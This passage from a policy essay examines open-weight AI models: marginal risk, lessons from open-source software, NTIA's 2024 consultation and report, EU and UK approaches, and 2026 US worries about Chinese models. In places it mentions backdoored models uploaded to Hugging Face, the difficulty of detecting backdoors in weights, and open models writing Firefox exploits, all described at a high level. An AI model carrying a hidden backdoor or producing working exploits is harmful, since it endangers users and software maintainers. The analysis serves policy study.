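| A version trained without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, released three months earlier | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

Moonshot can truthfully say that filtering made Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous, that a model better at hacking was already available to download, and that K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model. The first comparison shows that the filtering worked to some extent, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because nobody outside Moonshot had the unfiltered version. The second suggests that withholding K3.1 Pro would have achieved little on this measure. But DeepSeek could use the same reasoning to justify releasing its next model, by pointing to Moonshot's.

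The filtering's small effect also suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' success with biology will be hard to repeat in software security. A model that is good at programming can apparently work out much of what it needs to exploit a flaw, even if its developer has removed material that explicitly teaches this from the training data.

### Do defenders still have better tools?

The evidence on capability has changed a lot since Kapoor and colleagues filled in their cyber table. In early 2024 they could point to Llama 2 noticing a flaw in a short piece of code. By late 2026 open models could exploit flaws and carry out long attacks. Tests of these abilities don't measure how often criminals use the models, so the marginal risk could still be low in practice, but the models' lack of ability is no longer a reason to think so.

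The assumption about access still holds for now. The best closed models are better at finding flaws than any open one, and vetted defenders can use them. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that organisations need to get ready. He thought it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people.

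The second assumption, that defenders will use that time to invest in using the tools, looks much weaker. A six-month gap is short compared with how long people take to fix software. Maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November 2026. Better access to tools for finding flaws doesn't help much if the flaws stay unpatched until attackers have similar tools.

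Open-source development can give attackers a head start. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its public source code before the finished update reaches users. Anyone can read a fix and work out which flaw it repairs, but turning that knowledge into an attack used to take a skilled person. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written such attacks for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and that they needed only one click from the victim. Rescorla worried about the damage attackers do before users install a published fix. An open model that can write these attacks adds to that damage, and its developer cannot refuse the request.

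Some developers of open models accept that they need a wider margin of safety. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, wrote its November 2026 framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues say that the test thresholds for extra precautions should be more conservative for open models than for closed ones, because the same ability in an open model is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody can stop.

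## What did governments do with the software precedent?

In February 2024, the US government asked the public what the history of open-source software could teach it about model weights. At the time, the best open models could do little more than spot a flaw in a short piece of code. That July, the government decided not to restrict model weights. Advocates had cited plenty of software history, but a shortage of evidence about harm influenced the decision more. By 2026, officials and legislators in Washington were paying less attention to whether outsiders could fix a model and more to which country it came from.

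### The questions NTIA asked

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report back. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

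The job went to NTIA, part of the Commerce Department. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, has nine main questions and about 40 smaller ones. In one of the smaller ones, NTIA asked how open-source software policy is "analogous (or not)" to the availability of weights, and what lessons the history of open software and open data offers. It listed this under legal and business issues, next to questions about licences and competition.

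The questions about safety don't mention open-source software, although one asks how the risks of open weights compare with those of other software. Another asks whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread. The background section mentions software history only briefly, and in connection with science rather than security. It notes that published programming libraries had let researchers run and understand one another's algorithms.

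### What commenters took from software

The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* counted 362 comments and summarised 31 of them. NTIA's resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), put the total at 332. The Open Source Initiative campaigns for open source, and most of the comments it picked favour open models, so its list is weak evidence of what the typical commenter thought. NTIA quotes a wider range of views in its endnotes, including those of people who wanted developers to withhold weights.

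GitHub (2024), which belongs to Microsoft and hosts code for more than 100 million developers, called open-source software a public good and argued that open weights provide similar benefits. It wanted society to become more resilient to malicious use, and opposed "an attempt at security through obscurity". This stretches the phrase, because Kerckhoffs warned armies not to depend on a secret design to protect their own messages, whereas a developer that keeps its weights private is trying to deny attackers a tool.

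GitHub had a better example from software. Programmers rely on packages written by strangers, and they have developed ways to verify where a package came from and how it was built. GitHub pointed to early attempts to do the same for models. A bank could use such checks to confirm that it had downloaded the genuine model, but not that the model was safe.

GitHub also separated reckless use, such as deploying a model for a job it can't do properly, from malicious use. It thought open weights added no risk of reckless use compared with closed models, but accepted that they added some risk of malicious use.

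The Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America, took a broader view of the precedent. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) drew on a 1999 article by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Lessig compared open-source programming to basic science, in which each generation gives its progress to the next, and argued that the internet grew so fast because it was built on public standards. Trivedi and Meysenburg claimed less about security than most advocates did. They quoted the Wilson Center, another think tank, as saying that open and proprietary software "will inevitably contain vulnerabilities" and that the same good practices apply to both. That position is closer to Schryen's findings than Linus's law is. Trivedi and Meysenburg concluded that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, and wanted common rules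 for open and closed models.

The research organisation RAND accepted Linus's law almost in full. It told NTIA that "a wider set of eyes" makes people more likely to find and fix problems that the developers overlooked, as with open-source software. But RAND also suggested that structured access, in which people use a model through an API or under other conditions while the developer keeps the weights, could provide many of the same benefits at less risk. So a commenter could accept the software precedent and still doubt that developers needed to publish weights.

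Several commenters wanted more caution:

- **Anthony Barrett**, an AI risk researcher, said that developers should start with a staged release and publish the weights only once they were confident enough that they could manage the risks. Barrett added that independent researchers could evaluate models under protected access, without everyone else getting the weights.
- **The Transformative Futures Institute**, a non-profit that studies advanced AI, favoured structured access because it lets developers block misuse and keep testing for safety.
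- **The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security** did not want export controls yet, partly because of "the importance of open software", but asked the government to prepare them. It gave the example of Evo, a model that works with DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. A developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is therefore "far from final" once the weights are public.

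The Evo example is relevant to the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues later tested. Their filtered models resisted a lot of fine-tuning, but anyone with enough of the removed data can keep training the models on it.

The table lists these comments and three others. The selection shows the range of arguments but not how common each one was.

| Commenter | Type | What it wanted | Software precedent |
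|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Company | No restrictions on current evidence | Open source as a public good, obscurity, checking where packages come from |
| Intel | Company | Openness, with developers accountable for responsible design | Many people find and repair harms |
| Trivedi and Meysenburg | Civil society | Common rules for open and closed models | Linux and the internet as shared resources |
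| R Street | Think tank | No arbitrary limits on the power of open systems | None in the Open Source Initiative's summary |
| Center for a New American Security | Think tank | Open models near the Chinese level, but not the most advanced | Flaws are harder to isolate in weights than in code |
| RAND | Think tank | Consideration of structured access | Linus's law |
| Anthony Barrett | Safety researcher | Staged release | None in the passages NTIA quotes |
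| Transformative Futures Institute | Safety group | Structured access | None in the passage NTIA quotes |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | University centre | Export controls prepared for later use | The value of open software, as a reason to wait |

NTIA also heard CDT's cautious analogy with open-source software and Castro's argument from the failure of encryption controls.

### NTIA's three conditions for marginal risk

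NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk, which commenters generally supported, and made it stricter than the version that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. It said a risk or benefit is marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is different in size for open models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models and for other technology, such as search engines.
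3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The third condition matters for proposals to restrict weights because a restriction can do little about a model that people have already downloaded. In the invented example of criminals breaking into small companies, AI as a whole added 50 break-ins a year, including five from a new open model that raised the total from 145 to 150. Only those five would count under NTIA's test.

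Critics later pointed out that when risk is measured from the latest open model, small increases can add up. NTIA partly anticipated this. It wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, but it did not say how much total risk would be too much.

NTIA also saw that its test was hard to apply in time. Most research was on already-released models, so evidence that would justify restricting a model "might arise only after" its release.

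### Where software appears in the report

NTIA used software history mainly to discuss competition. It said that open-source software had added trillions of dollars to the world economy, and quoted Federal Trade Commission staff who thought open weights could bring similar gains in innovation and consumer choice. But it also noted that a few companies came to dominate the technology industry while open source spread, and that some of them used open source to set standards and benefit from volunteers' unpaid work. NTIA warned that open weights could likewise create an appearance of competition while a few companies kept most of the computing power and skilled staff.

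The report's discussion of public safety includes a version of Linus's law, though not by name. It says that open models let more people examine them, find vulnerabilities and "implement safety measures and patches". For this claim it cites only a technology trade group's remark that open models are easier to understand and test. A little later, NTIA says more cautiously that a developer may be able to use outside auditors' findings to improve "the model's next iteration". That is a realistic account of how repairs work, but improving the next version does not help people who keep using the old one.

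NTIA also wrote that scrutiny by the global community encourages accountability. In the endnote, it cited a security company's report about malicious models with a hidden back door on Hugging Face. The example shows outsiders catching a problem, but also that anyone can upload a dangerous file to a site that many developers trust.

In discussing cyberattacks, NTIA drew on Kapoor and colleagues to point out that the security tool Metasploit was already free and that hackers might not bother to replace methods that worked. It reasoned that attackers with few resources had been getting better tools for years, so AI might continue this trend without drastically changing it, and concluded that the marginal risk was unclear. It also adopted CISA's distinction between harms that a model's deployer wants and those the deployer doesn't, and agreed that unwanted harms are easier to prevent.

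NTIA gave the free-speech argument one sentence, reporting that some commenters thought the First Amendment would protect the sharing of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software. It cited Rozenshtein's opposing view in an endnote and took no position.

The body of NTIA's report does not mention Heartbleed, Log4Shell or the xz backdoor, which had become public four months earlier. It also does not discuss the encryption controls of the 1990s. NTIA therefore took little from past cases of poorly maintained open software or from the government's own experience of restricting publication, the two parts of the record that would have been most useful to it.

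### Thin evidence and the burden of proof

NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions now or to rule them out permanently. It added that banning releases would make that evidence harder to gather.

This reasoning would be nearly the same without the report's references to open-source software. The software precedent helped make the cyber risk look like a continuation of an old trend, and it supported some of the claimed benefits. But NTIA was just as uncertain about biological weapons, where it relied on research about AI and biology and had no comparable software precedent.

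Because the evidence was thin, the conclusion depended partly on who bore the burden of proof. NTIA put it on those who wanted restrictions, saying that limits on access "should require significant evidence of risk". It described its approach as following longstanding US policies that supported widespread access to digital technology, and cited the Clinton administration's 1997 preference for letting the internet industry regulate itself. History therefore influenced the conclusion through a general American habit of leaving new technology alone, and NTIA didn't have to accept the claim that models become safer when more people can inspect them.

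NTIA did find clear evidence of one kind of harm. It concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk of sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, compared with both closed models and older technology. But the models people used to make these images were too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so restricting models in that category would not have affected them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million parameters.

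### Collect, evaluate and act

NTIA's plan for monitoring has three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should encourage audits and disclosure, and require them where appropriate. It should also support research and keep a list of specific risks, each with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should compare the warning signs with the thresholds, and measure how long open models take to match new abilities in closed ones. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway".
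3. **Act if necessary.** If the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits, the government could restrict access to some models or reduce the harm in another way.

An appendix to NTIA's report shows how this might work for a weapon that someone builds with a model's help. Officials would ask how much training the person needs and how easy the materials are to buy. If only people with a doctorate could build it, and the materials came from heavily regulated suppliers, the government would do nothing. If a hobbyist could build it with materials from equally regulated suppliers, the government would consider restricting the models. If someone with a master's degree could build it with materials sold freely by a specialist supplier, the government could restrict either the models or the materials.

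NTIA said this was an illustration, and the report sets no actual thresholds. The example also suits physical weapons better than cyberattacks. An attacker with a capable model needs only a computer and a vulnerable target, so the government has no materials to restrict. The nearest substitute for such restrictions is getting people to patch their software.

The lag between closed and open models was worth measuring because a closed model's abilities give some warning of what open models will soon do. Commenters' estimates in 2024 ranged from six months to about a year and a half, while Meta said no general estimate was possible. By July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. That leaves little time to gather evidence, agree that a model has crossed a threshold and find the legal authority to act. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked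 the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### Britain and the European Union

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models in February 2024, the same month that NTIA asked for comments. The committee treated openness mainly as a competition issue. It wanted the British government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to avoid stifling low-risk open models, but not to favour open developers over closed ones.

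On security, the committee repeated a warning from Google DeepMind that once a model is openly available, people can get around any safeguard and nobody can reverse the spread of its abilities. The committee's position was similar to NTIA's, but it paid less attention to marginal risk and more to the inability to recall a model.

The software analogy had a more direct effect in the European Union. In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several others published a joint paper arguing that the law should not treat people who collaborate on open-source components as it treats companies that sell finished products. GitHub later cited its blog post about this in its comment to NTIA.

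The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partially exempts open-source models. A developer can skip some of the technical documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The reasoning is that people can inspect such a model for themselves. But legislators accepted one of the critics' main points, that weights alone are not equivalent to source code. The developer still has to summarise its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, because publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal what the data contained.

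The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU therefore followed the software analogy except for the most capable models. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that narrowed the exemption further by excluding licences, such as Llama's, that impose conditions on companies with very large numbers of users.

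This approach is more predictable than NTIA's, since developers can calculate in advance whether the exemption applies. But a fixed number can become outdated. NTIA noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, even though the smaller model fell outside the executive order's definition.

### From bugs and misuse to supply

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, six months after NTIA reported. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which said that the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models while leaving each developer to decide what to release. Its reasons were that start-ups could use open models without depending on a closed provider, organisations could keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics needed the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan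 also said that open models could become global standards, which gave them "geostrategic value", and that the United States needed leading ones "founded on American values".

The plan's section on open models neither claims that having many reviewers makes them safer nor weighs misuse against the benefits. The plan also gave NTIA, whose assignment a year earlier had been to watch for danger, the new job of bringing people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

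Competition with China was already a concern in 2024, when NTIA wrote that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. Its main fear was that American weights would leave the country and that Chinese developers and armed forces would use them. It cited the Center for a New American Security, which said leading Chinese laboratories had trained their own models using Llama's architecture and methods. NTIA also hoped that developing countries would rely less on models from rival powers if they could download good American ones.

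By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, and the worry had reversed. In August, CISA issued guidance for federal agencies on open-source software. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the guidance said that such software is "no more or less risky than other software", and that the main difference is that agencies can assess the code directly without relying on a vendor's assurances. This summarizes the research better than most advocates or critics of open weights did. It is also more neutral than CISA's 2024 article, which said that transparency strengthens the security of open-source software.

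The guidance treated models differently. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that agencies and other organisations should check whether they can see a model's training data and training process. If they can't, CISA recommends that they treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance (an incomplete record of where it came from and how it was made) and manage the risk more strictly. This advice builds on CISA's 2024 warning that users have only a limited ability to verify such models. Most well-known open-weight models would fail CISA's check, wherever they come from.

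In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", they found that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

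Part of this resembles an old concern about software supply chains, which Log4Shell and the xz backdoor both raised. Nobody can yet reliably find a backdoor by inspecting a model's weights, so a federal agency has a reason to care who trained it. But the same reasoning applies to an American model with secret training data, which would pass a test based on nationality but fail CISA's.

The House chairs also proposed a different kind of restriction from the one NTIA had considered. NTIA asked whether to stop developers from publishing weights, so that criminals and foreign governments couldn't get them. The chairs wanted to stop certain Americans from using weights that were already public. The government can enforce such a rule more easily, because it has authority over contractors and infrastructure operators. The rule could protect them from a back door hidden in a model, but it would do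 nothing about an attacker who downloads the same model.
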